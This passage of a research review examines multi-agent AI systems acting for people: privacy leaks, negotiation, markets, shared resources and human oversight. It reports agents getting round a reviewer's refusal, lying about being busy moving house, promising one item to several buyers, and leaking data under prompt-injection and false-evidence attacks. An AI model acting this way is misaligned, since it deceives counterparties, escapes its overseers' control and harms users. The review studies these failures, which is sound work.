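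To measure how often this happens, they created 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive items, such as a diagnosis or an account number, but the task required only three of them. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. These models are much older than the ones Gupta and colleagues tested.

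| Where the leak appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Final answer from a single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer from two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| The two agents' shared memory | 46.7% |
| Anywhere in the two-agent system | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all two-agent runs, sensitive data leaked inside the system but did not appear in the final answer. The abstract describes this figure as the share of violations that an audit of final answers would miss. But only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, so such an audit would miss about 61% (41.7 / 68.9) of the runs with a leak.

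Half the scenarios included an attack, but attacks had little effect on how often messages leaked. Even without an attack, messages leaked in 69.3% of runs. The choice of model mattered much more. Messages leaked in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing as a leak, even between two agents in the same system. They acknowledge that such sharing doesn't always breach confidentiality, but argue that it increases the risk of a breach, since somebody may later read the logs or take over an agent. In a federated network, the receiving agent often belongs to someone else. If Joe's agent sends his medical record to the broker's agent, the message itself discloses the record to an outside company.

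### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Gupta and colleagues tested whether giving each person a separate agent keeps their information apart better than a single shared agent does. They used eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, all with the strong privacy instruction. The first row gives averages, and the others give ranges across the models.

| | One agent for everyone | One agent each, with a coordinator | One agent each, without a coordinator |
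|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts used or passed on | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| Hidden facts that reached the wrong colleague | 100%, by definition | 10.8–25.0% | 10.2–33.6% |
| Necessary facts gathered | 90.6–98.7% | 55.3–86.8% | 44.6–69.4% |
| Runs with at least one failure | 100%, by definition | 84.4–100% | 79.6–100% |

Separate agents used fewer inappropriate facts, but they also gathered fewer of the facts they needed, so much of the improvement came from sharing less information overall. Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right decision in 83.3% of runs as a single agent and 71.1% as separate agents without a coordinator. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 76.3% to 41.9%.

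Gupta and colleagues conclude that none of the arrangements they tested protects privacy acceptably. The failure rates support this, but they include more than leaks. A run fails if it leaks a single fact or misses a single necessary one, so an agent that said nothing would also fail. The single agent's failure rate is 100% by definition, because the researchers assume that anything it knows is available to every colleague.

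The colleagues in these scenarios cooperate, and one organisation could govern the whole system. Hannah and the hotel have less in common, and the hotel would gain from learning her limit.

### When somebody tries to get the secret

*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gave each simulated person a separate workspace with private files, records, tools and rules. Agents could not see one another's workspaces and had to exchange messages. The 124 tasks included hotel bookings, price negotiations, medical coordination and software repairs. The researchers ran each task once without an attack and once with each of four kinds of attack.

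In a privacy attack, the attacker tries to get protected information to someone who should not have it. In the travel tasks, for example, an attacker might offer an upgrade as a reason to ask for a traveller's private details. In a security attack, the attacker plants false evidence or instructions, such as a fake reference price that the buyer's agent then uses in a purchase. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-5.2 judged that it had caused the intended harm.

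| | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 251 of 799 (31.4%) | 331 of 778 (42.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 106 | 0 of 105 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53 of 106 (50.0%) | 45 of 104 (43.3%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 42 of 94 (44.7%) | 60 of 92 (65.2%) |

These totals come from the paper's detailed results, because its discussion of failures gives larger numbers of attacks that don't match them.

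Separate workspaces don't prevent leaks on their own. They stop Hannah's agent from opening Joe's calendar, but Joe's agent can still describe what is in it. In one software task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 read its owner's private checklist and told other agents about protected tests. The team finished the repair, so the leak would not have appeared in a record of completed tasks.

Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a model can resist most of these attacks. GPT-5.2 judged that none of 106 attempts succeeded, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. When Opus 4.7 judged the same evidence, it found three successful privacy attacks and two successful security attacks on itself. Opus 4.7 also completed fewer tasks during privacy attacks (35.5%) than without an attack (61.3%), so an attacker who fails to learn Hannah's budget may still stop her from getting a room.

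### Why the percentages don't compare

The four studies count different things, so their results can't show which kind of network leaks most.

| Study | What the main percentage counts | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Jiang | Private facts that agents stated or hinted at | Agents for one or more people, mostly cooperating |
| Gupta and colleagues | Inappropriate facts that agents used or passed on in at least one of three runs | Cooperative colleagues who share a system |
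| El Yagoubi and colleagues | Runs in which at least one sensitive item leaked | Two agents in one system, under attack in half the scenarios |
| Wang and colleagues | Attacks that caused the intended harm | Agents in separate workspaces, facing deliberate attacks |

Measured leakage can depend heavily on whether a study counts leaked facts or runs with at least one leak. Suppose an agent should keep 26 facts private in each run and has a 4% chance of leaking each one, independently of the others. The expected share of facts leaked is 4%, but the expected share of runs with at least one leak is 1 − 0.96²⁶, or about 65%.

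Comparisons within a study avoid this problem and are the best guide to what helps.

### Which remedies reduce leakage?

Some remedies reduce the total amount of leakage, while others move it to a place that fewer people check.

| Remedy | Effect on leakage | Cost or side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to protect privacy (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | Final answers with a leak fell from 48% to 19% | Leakage inside the system barely changed, from 31% to 29% |
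| A filter on the final answer (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | Final answers with a leak fell from 48% to 1% | Leakage inside the system stayed at 31% |
| A filter on the facts an agent gathers (Gupta and colleagues) | Inappropriate facts fell from 24.8% to about 6% | Necessary facts fell from 97.0% to 77.9% |
| Private memories plus a shared one (Gupta and colleagues) | Inappropriate facts in messages fell from 9.9% to 6.4% | Facts exposed to the wrong people rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0% |
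| Access rules outside the model (El Yagoubi and colleagues) | Leakage inside the system fell from 31.5% to 2.4% | Completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9% |

Shared memory mostly moved the leakage from messages to the shared store. Agents sent fewer messages because they could look facts up, but the store held facts that some of its readers should not have seen. Leakage rates also remained high with other memory arrangements. Other agents cannot read an agent's private memory, but its owner can still repeat what it holds, and it can also store secrets that other agents have already passed on.

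Privacy instructions can stop agents from disclosing facts in full, but they can also lead agents to hint at facts they would otherwise have left out. Wang and Jiang gave agents privacy rules, a checklist for sharing as little as possible, and vague phrases to use in place of sensitive facts. Of the facts that agents had previously disclosed in full, they now only hinted at or left out between 77% and 93%. But they also hinted at 10% to 20% of the facts they had previously left out. For example, an agent that would have said nothing about its user's diet might now mention "some health considerations". Overall, leakage fell from 36% to 32% in settings with one or two parties and rose from 11% to 13% in larger groups.

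Wang and Jiang call this the "abstraction paradox". Its size depends on whether an approved vague phrase should count as a leak. One passage in the paper says the judge used the list of acceptable phrases to recognise proper sharing, but another says the judge never received the list. Either way, Joe's agent should send his free weekends without mentioning health, because his friends can infer from even a vague reason that there is something to ask about.

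Access rules outside the model gave the most promising result. In this test, software between the agents removed any sensitive item that a message or memory was not supposed to contain, even if the model had included it. However, the test covered only 120 scenarios, and the software had a correct list of permitted items for each one, so somebody had already made the judgment that the model was supposed to make. Gupta and colleagues make the same point about their own best case, in which agents received cleaned-up facts with privacy labels.

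For a hotel booking, people could write much of that list in advance. A federated network could require agents to exchange fixed forms with fields for dates, number of guests and price range, but no field for a reason. Credentials with selective disclosure would similarly limit what agents reveal about identity. Free text is harder to control. In tests by El Yagoubi and colleagues, 82% of the detected leaks were paraphrases or similar disclosures that simple pattern matching would miss.

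The rules also have to let agents share enough information to do their work. When El Yagoubi and colleagues blocked all sharing of sensitive data in 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of the tasks. Joe's agent can't help choose a weekend if it isn't allowed to reveal anything from his calendar.

Even a perfect form can't stop others from inferring private facts from an agent's answers. Suppose the broker knows that Hannah's limit is between €300 and €700, and her agent answers honestly whether she can afford any price. The broker asks about €500, then about the middle of the remaining range. Each answer halves the range, so four answers narrow it from €400 to €25 without her agent stating the limit. Her agent could avoid this by asking for a list of offers and choosing one without explaining why it rejected the rest. Wang and Jiang found that, even with all their safeguards, agents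 still revealed private facts through combinations of harmless ones.

### People who never chose the agent

Joe can limit what his own agent shares, but Hannah decides what hers may read and send, and the people who write to her have no control over it. If Joe emails her about his appointments and she has given her agent access to her inbox, the agent can read his message.

Hannah's permission is therefore not enough to decide whether the agent may use Joe's message. Joe wrote to a friend in confidence, and under contextual integrity, passing his message to an agent must also fit that understanding. He might not mind if the agent used it once to rule out a weekend, but he might object if the agent stored it for months or used it to explain his absence to someone else.

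The problem is larger in a group chat, because one member's decision to connect an agent affects everyone. The four studies barely cover this. Wang and Jiang simulated group chats in which every participant already had an agent, and they specified in advance what each agent could share. Gupta and colleagues' hospital scenarios involve patients who don't use the system, but they based the rules on official policies and procedures, not on each patient's wishes.

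An agent could give people like Joe some protection by announcing that it is reading a chat and by treating permission to read, keep and send messages separately. Hannah might let it read the group's messages to find a date, but require it to delete its notes after the trip and ask her before it posts anything. Deletion is the hardest of these to carry out. If Joe asks Hannah to remove his message, she also has to find any summary her agent saved and any copy it sent to the broker.

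## What happens when the people behind the agents want different things?

The three friends want cheap rooms, the hotel in Trieste wants a high price, and the broker wants its commission. Suppose the friends would pay up to €90 per room per night and the hotel would accept as little as €60. Any price in between leaves both sides better off than no booking. The two sides therefore have €30 per room per night to divide, or €270 for three rooms over three nights.

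Hannah's agent offers €65, the hotel's agent asks for €85, and each calls its price final. If neither gives way, the friends stay at home and the rooms stay empty, although each agent did its best to get its principal a good price. A price of €89 would be bad for the friends but good for the hotel, while a failed negotiation is bad for both.

The broker's interests can also conflict with the friends'. Suppose this hotel would settle for €75 and pays the broker a 5% commission, while a similar hotel nearby charges €90 and pays 15%. If the broker's agent recommends the more expensive hotel, the broker earns €87.75 more over the stay and the friends pay €135 more, even though no software has malfunctioned. Reid and colleagues trace the new failures under federated governance to misaligned incentives of this kind.

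### Agents that traded for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods. One employee received the same model of snowboard that he already owned, but most were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

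Every agent in this market ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. At the same time, Anthropic ran three more markets with the same people and goods, in which nothing changed hands. In two of these, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead.

People with Opus as their agent made about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

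The losing side didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither party, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, the share who would prefer Opus could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%, so the survey can't show that people couldn't tell the difference. However, the participants saw the results of all four markets before they answered, while someone who sells a bicycle in an ordinary market sees only one price and has even less chance of noticing.

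Project Deal is evidence that agents can trade for people who know each other and want the experiment to work. Its evidence about stronger and weaker models comes from the markets where no goods were exchanged.

### Closing a deal is easier than getting a good one

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests how well newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, bargain for a user. In its simulated sales, the buyer and the seller each have a secret limit, like the €90 and €60 in Trieste. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but the buyer's agent usually paid close to its user's limit, so almost all the gain went to the seller. In the Trieste example, the friends would pay nearly €90 a night. Instructing GPT-5.4 to get the best possible result for the user raised its share of the gain by only 12 percentage points.

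A weaker model can't be the whole explanation, because the seller always ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which did just as badly when it was the buyer. The seller also always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, and this may have pulled the final price up. Letting the buyer make the first offer would test that.

### The first offer usually wins

Buyers can protect themselves by comparing sellers, but agents may not do this well. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one. The models ranged from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), and all now have successors.

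Agents chose the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage over later proposals, but the advantage was only 4.5-fold in the least biased case, where GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Even so, a business with such customers would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what it offers.

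When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injections often redirected every payment to the manipulator.

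Later work suggests that newer models still have these problems. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) finds that AI shoppers strongly favour options that come first. It also measures the value of marketing phrases in money. If an agent pays €8 more for a room because the listing says "award-winning", the phrase is worth €8 to the hotel. *Toolflation* (2026) studied markets for software tools in which the buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that seller agents distorted these markets by tailoring their descriptions to AI buyers without being told to.

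### Promising the same room twice

A hotel has a reason to promise one room to two guests. If each guest has a 30% chance of cancelling, a single booking leaves the room empty 30% of the time, and two bookings leave it empty only 9% of the time. But 49% of the time both guests arrive and one of them has nowhere to sleep, so guests bear most of the harm from a practice that mainly benefits the hotel.

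*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in simulated second-hand markets with 100 agents each. The researchers gave each of five models control of 20 agents for a week and left the other 80 unchanged. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. All five models still tried to promise the same item to several buyers, 71 times in total. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, the number rose to 107.

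The researchers also told agents outright to exploit other traders. The share of agreed sales that went through with the item missing or its condition overstated then rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. The increase was largest for GPT-5.4, from 13.9% to 55.5%, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 13.1% to 16.2%. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling items the agents had never had.

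Agents can also say false things without any such incentive. In Project Deal, one agent explained a late reply by claiming it had been busy moving house.

### Emptying a shared lake

Agents that use the same resources can harm each other without negotiating. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studies this with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in one lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month indefinitely.

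If one agent takes 20 tons instead of 10, it gains 10 tons, but only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. From then on, the group can take only 40 tons a month without shrinking the stock further, so each agent gets 8 tons instead of 10. The group loses 10 tons a month, but the greedy agent bears only 2 tons of that. Over a year, its own losses would still exceed its gain, so a patient agent would hold back if it trusted the others to do so too.

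Without that trust, holding back makes little sense. If the other four agents take 20 tons each, the fifth can take the last 20. If it takes only 10, the 10 tons left in the lake double to 20, and its equal share of those is 4 tons, so it gives up 10 tons to get 4 back.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and two similar problems. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for a full year in 53.3% of runs, and most of the others never did. Adding a selfish newcomer reduced GPT-4o's rate to 33.3%. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse, and so did prompting them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

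These models are now old, but greater intelligence alone may not make agents cooperate. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of agents that share an energy supply, cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation. Outside experiments, AI companies' crawlers, competing to download training data, have overloaded small code-hosting sites and taken some offline. When Resy locked out users whose agents kept checking for tables, it was protecting a shared resource from the same kind of use.

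### Why one member's restraint fails

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, examined what happens when users copy whoever does best. In one of their games, each agent effectively has €1 to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among everyone, including those who contributed nothing.

| One agent's choice | Everyone else's choice | Its payoff in a group of 4 | Its payoff in a group of 64 |
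|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | Contribute | €2.00 | €2.00 |
| Keep | Contribute | €2.50 | €2.97 |
| Contribute | Keep | €0.50 | €0.03 |
| Keep | Keep | €1.00 | €1.00 |

Each agent earns €2 if all contribute and €1 if all keep their money. But an agent that keeps its euro always earns exactly €1 more than a contributor in the same group. Anyone who copies the higher earner will therefore copy the selfish agent, and payoffs drift towards €1. Group size matters because a contributor gets back 50 cents from its own euro in a group of four, but only 3 cents in a group of 64.

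Willis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies for this game and two others, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited. They then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher-earning users. In larger groups, the population settled on mostly selfish strategies, and total payoffs were low.

The same could happen to a considerate company in a federated network. Suppose the maker of Hannah's agent lets it check a booking site only once an hour, while other makers' agents check every ten seconds. The site is still overloaded, and the other agents get the rooms that become available. If Hannah switches to another product, the considerate maker has lost a customer without protecting the site.

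### Prices that rise without an agreement

Hotels can end up charging more even if their agents never exchange a message. Suppose two hotels each spend €40 to provide a room and have 20 guests a night between them. Guests choose the cheaper hotel, or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both hotels charge €100, each makes a profit of €600 a night. If one cuts its price to €90 and the other is slow to react, the cheaper hotel gets all 20 guests and makes €1,000.

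Now suppose both hotels have pricing agents that check the competitor's price every minute and match it. The same cut wins no extra guests, and each hotel makes €500. If one tries €110 and the other follows, each makes €700, provided the guests still come. Each agent has learned that cuts don't pay and increases sometimes do. Economists call this tacit collusion. It is hard to prove from prices alone, because two hotels may also raise prices together when a conference fills the city.

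The best evidence from a real market concerns older pricing software. In "Algorithmic Pricing and Competition" (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied German petrol stations, though they had to infer from pricing patterns which stations had adopted such software. Where two or three stations competed, their profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. For language models, the evidence comes from simulation. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), agents running on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level without instructions to collude.

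### What people could gain

Agents can make searching take much less time and effort. Hannah wouldn't phone thirty hotels to ask whether their rooms face a tram stop, but her agent could ask all of them within minutes. When Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents the three businesses that matched each request best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Even with ordinary search, most of the commercial models did better than picking the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring the customer's other requirements.

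Agents could also help people who dislike haggling. In Project Deal, people who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices than those who didn't, so a shy person might do as well as a pushy one. People with better models would have the advantage instead, which is fairer only if good models are cheap.

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulates car rentals with an optional extra that customers paid for unless they cancelled it online in time. Customers without an assistant cancelled in time in 36% of rentals, compared with 97% for customers whose assistant could cancel for them. Assistants also made sure that customers finished booking, while customers without one ended up with no car on one day in six.

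The sellers responded by lowering fees and raising the daily rate. Customers who adopted assistants saved $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't respond and $8.70 after they did. Customers without assistants paid 38 cents more on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This is ordinary repricing, and the study didn't test for collusion.

The simulated customers opened the terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field research found that at most 1% of real shoppers do so. When an assistant only advised them, the simulated customers cancelled in time in 93% of rentals, but real people may follow advice less often. Huang and Xiao cite one encouraging randomised field experiment, in which a tool that showed the full price removed most of the overcharge from hidden fees.

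### Choosing a remedy

A cancellation period suits agents that take the first offer, because Hannah's agent can book at once and keep looking. But sellers can make cancelling hard. When customers could cancel only by phone, Huang and Xiao's assistants cancelled in time in only 13% of cases, so a network would need to require sellers to accept cancellations through the same channel as bookings. The law doesn't always give buyers a right to cancel. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive gives online shoppers 14 days to withdraw from most purchases but exempts hotel rooms booked for specific dates.

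Free cancellation can also cause a new shared-resource problem. If every agent holds rooms at ten hotels and cancels nine, the hotels look full when they aren't and have more reason to overbook.

Enforceable commitments deal with broken promises more directly. The BazaarBench platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A network that did so automatically would prevent most cases of sellers promising the same item to more than one buyer, whatever the agents intended. Wang and colleagues also recalculated earnings as if every inspection exposed a missing or misdescribed item and the buyer then refused it. Honest agents would have earned $17.65 a week and exploitative ones $18.18, reducing the reward for cheating from about $13 to 53 cents. This is an ideal case, since real inspectors miss things and a buyer can't inspect a parcel before it arrives.

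Quotas address the reason restraint fails, because a member that limits itself knows that its competitors face the same limit. But quotas have to change with the size of the resource. Suppose one agent overfishes the lake once, leaving 80 tons for the next month, and everyone then obeys a fixed quota of 10 tons. The stock falls to 60, then to 20, and the agents catch the last fish in the fourth month. A quota that split half the current stock among the five agents would have kept the lake at 80 tons. Quotas also have to apply to people or companies rather than agents, or anyone could get a larger share by running more agents. They also need someone to impose them, which an open environment lacks.

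Somebody also has to watch the whole population of agents, because each agent's conduct can look reasonable on its own. Two negotiations to sell a tablet can each look fine until an observer sees that the seller owns only one. Matching a competitor's price is also normal, and only a record of the whole market can show that no seller ever undercuts another. Willis and colleagues want developers to test agents in simulated populations before releasing them. A simulation can't predict every strategy that real competitors will copy, so a network would still need to monitor live trading.

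Public monitoring can backfire when the problem is high prices. In Perth, a government scheme publishes every petrol station's price for the next day. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos showed in "Learning to Coordinate" (2019) that the city's large petrol chains used price leadership and experiments to raise prices together over about three years. People made those decisions, but pricing agents could read the same data every minute, so a network's monitor may do better to keep live prices private and publish them later.

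## How well do people and agents work together?

Many safeguards for agents rely on a person checking something, as when Hannah reads the cancellation terms before her agent makes a booking. Such a check is limited by the person's information, attention and power to refuse, which vary with their role.

### Five parts a person can play

| Part | Example | What they need to know | What they should be able to stop |
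|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | Hannah, whose agent books a room | What the agent has spent, promised and disclosed for her | Anything her agent does, including work it has passed on |
| Teammate | A travel planner who edits itineraries with the broker's agent | Which parts the agent wrote and what it is changing now | Changes to their shared work |
| Reviewer | An employee who approves the broker's non-refundable bookings | What the action will do, whether anyone can undo it, and who authorised it | The action, and others like it |
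| Counterparty | The hotel's night manager, who answers an agent's phone call | That the caller is software, whom it represents and what it may agree to | The conversation, and any deal before it binds the hotel |
| Bystander | Joe's sister, whose emails his agent reads | That an agent is reading them | Storage and further use of what she wrote |

One person can have several roles, and some combinations are risky. For example, an employee who earns a bonus for each completed booking has a reason to approve bad ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore recommends that reviewers not benefit from the actions they approve.

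Refusing one action may not stop an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If a reviewer rejects a non-refundable room at one hotel, the agent may book a non-refundable room at another. To prevent this, the reviewer must be able to forbid all non-refundable bookings.

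### One person and one agent

The most detailed evidence about teammates comes from pairs. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited 2,234 Americans in October 2024 to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another person or with a GPT-4o agent. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat window. Every ten seconds, the agent could send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. It could do everything a person could except submit the finished ad.

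People working with an agent each produced 50% more ads than people working with another person, but a second person added more to total output than an agent did. Based on the totals, one person with an agent made about 5.8 ads, while two people together made about 7.7.

Even the agent's contribution to the 5.8 is unknown, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. Two people may slow each other down, and both members of a human pair had to confirm each ad, so a person with a useless agent might also have made more ads than each of them did.

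Another 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. They rated text from pairs with an agent 0.32 points higher than text from pairs without one, and images 0.14 points lower. Ads from pairs with an agent were also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared 4.9 million times. Ads from the two kinds of pair did about equally well in clicks, cost per click and reading time. Better text brought slightly more clicks, but the agents' advantage in text led to an increase of only about 1%.

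People working with an agent sent 56% more messages than people working with a human partner, more of them about the task, and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text. Friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs, but with worse ads in pairs with an agent, where instructions and planning were associated with better ads. However, Ju and Aral did not assign people a style of conversation, so those who were good at the job may have talked differently.

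Participants learned only afterwards whether their partner was a human or an agent. Of those with an agent, 94.5% had recognised it, but only 57.4% of those with a human were confident of that. The rest suspected software or were undecided. Callers who expect an agent could similarly suspect an honest night manager of being one.

### Larger groups

Most experiments on mixed teams use very small teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) found 34 papers in which one person worked with one AI system. Some experiments had multiple people or multiple AI systems, but none had both.

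Even simple bots can help a larger group. In "Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments" (2017), Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis gave groups of 20 a puzzle in which each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. In some groups, three players were bots. When these bots had central positions and chose a colour at random one time in ten, the median time to a solution fell by more than half. This is probably because a random move can break the deadlock that occurs when each player has chosen the best colour available but the group still has a conflict.

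*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a driving game that produced the main result stated in its title. The researchers also ran 24 mixed rooms of 20 players, with 5, 10 or 15 GPT agents in each. If agents and people react to a warning in opposite ways, a mixed group might spread across the roads better than a group of only agents or only people. But the researchers filled the rooms needing more people first, so the rooms differed in who arrived early as well as in their mix of people and agents.

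*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) also found that adding collaborators could lower a team's performance when nothing coordinated them. The study ran 1,482 sessions of data analysis with AI agents and simulated people. Giving the team a shared memory and having a designated member approve certain actions improved the results, most clearly in teams of three. Because simulated people don't get bored or want to stop, the experiment can't show how long real reviewers would keep this up.

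Working with a person can make a capable AI system perform worse. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Some newer work is more favourable to mixing people and AI. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) used a word-guessing game in which people and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents took turns at random, building on earlier guesses.

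*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) covers a deployment in which more than 20 teams at a technology company shared an agent for five months. The agent took part in group chats, documents and bug reports, and an administrator in each team chose which folders it could read by default. That arrangement works because one employer governs everybody, whereas Hannah, Joe and Wen have no such administrator.

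In all these studies, the members shared a goal, played for themselves or had the same employer. None had several people each bringing an agent to bargain with the others. Anthropic's Project Deal came closer, since its agents traded on behalf of 69 people, but those people did not take part in the bargaining. Such experiments are becoming easier to run. *Pairit* (2026) describes a new version of Ju and Aral's platform that allows any number of people and agents in one session.

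### UNaIVERSE and the Turing Hotel

UNaIVERSE, a platform from researchers in Italy, lets people and agents join a network and take part under the same rules. People use a web page and agents use a programming interface. Each community, called a world, gives a new member a role that determines what the member may do at each stage. A central server issues the tokens that prove members' identities, and messages travel through a peer-to-peer network.

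In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) used one of these worlds for a group version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The experiment involved 17 people and 19 agents running on four fairly small open models. A manager program randomly assigned them to rooms of four, replaced their names with letters and let them talk for three minutes. Everyone, including the agents, then had to say which of the others were human.

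When asked to identify the humans, people had an accuracy of 72.1% and agents 46.9%. According to the paper, an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else, so a guesser would be right one time in eight. The paper's other figures suggest that 72.1% is less impressive than this comparison implies, since people found 65.8% of the humans and only half of those they called human were.

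If the accuracy refers to single judgements, the figures are consistent with 28 of every 100 judgements being about humans and 72 about agents. People would have correctly identified 18 humans and 54 agents, making 72 correct judgements, while missing 10 humans and mistaking 18 agents for humans. Someone who called everyone an agent would also have got 72 right, so the experiment is weak evidence that people can pick out the humans in a group.

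It is clearer how much each side wrote. Each agent sent about 3.5 times as many messages as each person, and agents' messages were more than three times as long, so an agent wrote roughly ten times as many words as a person. If three agents joined the friends' group chat and wrote this much, Wen's remark that he can't sleep near a tram line could easily be overlooked. Limiting how often agents can post would help.

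The people and agents were equals, but the world's operator had access to all their conversations. The manager relayed every message and sent the conversations to the world's own node, which stored them for the researchers. Di Maio and colleagues describe the exchanges as closed to third parties, but this doesn't exclude whoever runs the world. Members of a federated network would need to agree on who the operator is and what it may keep.

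### How many requests can one person review?

Suppose a travel company runs 40 agents that each make 30 decisions an hour, or 1,200 in total. The agents refer 5% of these decisions to a person, or 60 an hour. A reviewer who needs two minutes for each can handle only 30 an hour, half of what the agents send.

The other 30 join a queue. After four hours, 120 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait four hours for its turn. By then the hotel may have sold the room. The reviewer can keep up only by halving the time she spends on each request, and the easiest way to do that is to decide without reading it.

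| What the agents refer to a person | Requests an hour | Reviewing time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 1,200 | 40 hours |
| 5% of decisions | 60 | 2 hours |
| Only irreversible actions, if these are 1% of decisions | 12 | 24 minutes |

With only irreversible actions to check, the reviewer could spend up to five minutes on each. The saving depends on how many actions are irreversible. Payments and non-refundable bookings clearly are, and so is sending a message that mentions Joe's hospital appointments. If another 4% of decisions involve sending private information, the total returns to 60 requests an hour. A refundable booking also becomes irreversible once the cancellation deadline passes, so somebody has to notice a mistake before then.

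If the 40 agents belonged to 40 people, each owner would get a request every 40 minutes, which is manageable. But each would see only their own agent's requests, so nobody would notice if all 40 agents asked to hold rooms at the same small hotel.

### Do people stop paying attention?

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, software practitioners described becoming less careful over time when reviewing agents' requests and clicking through familiar ones. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched to approving everything automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of requests per session. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the user's files. Collections of reports like this can't show how often careful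 reviewers succeed.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action at first and gets worse after a certain number of requests. With a capacity of 25 requests, the formula is:

chance of catching a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − 25)

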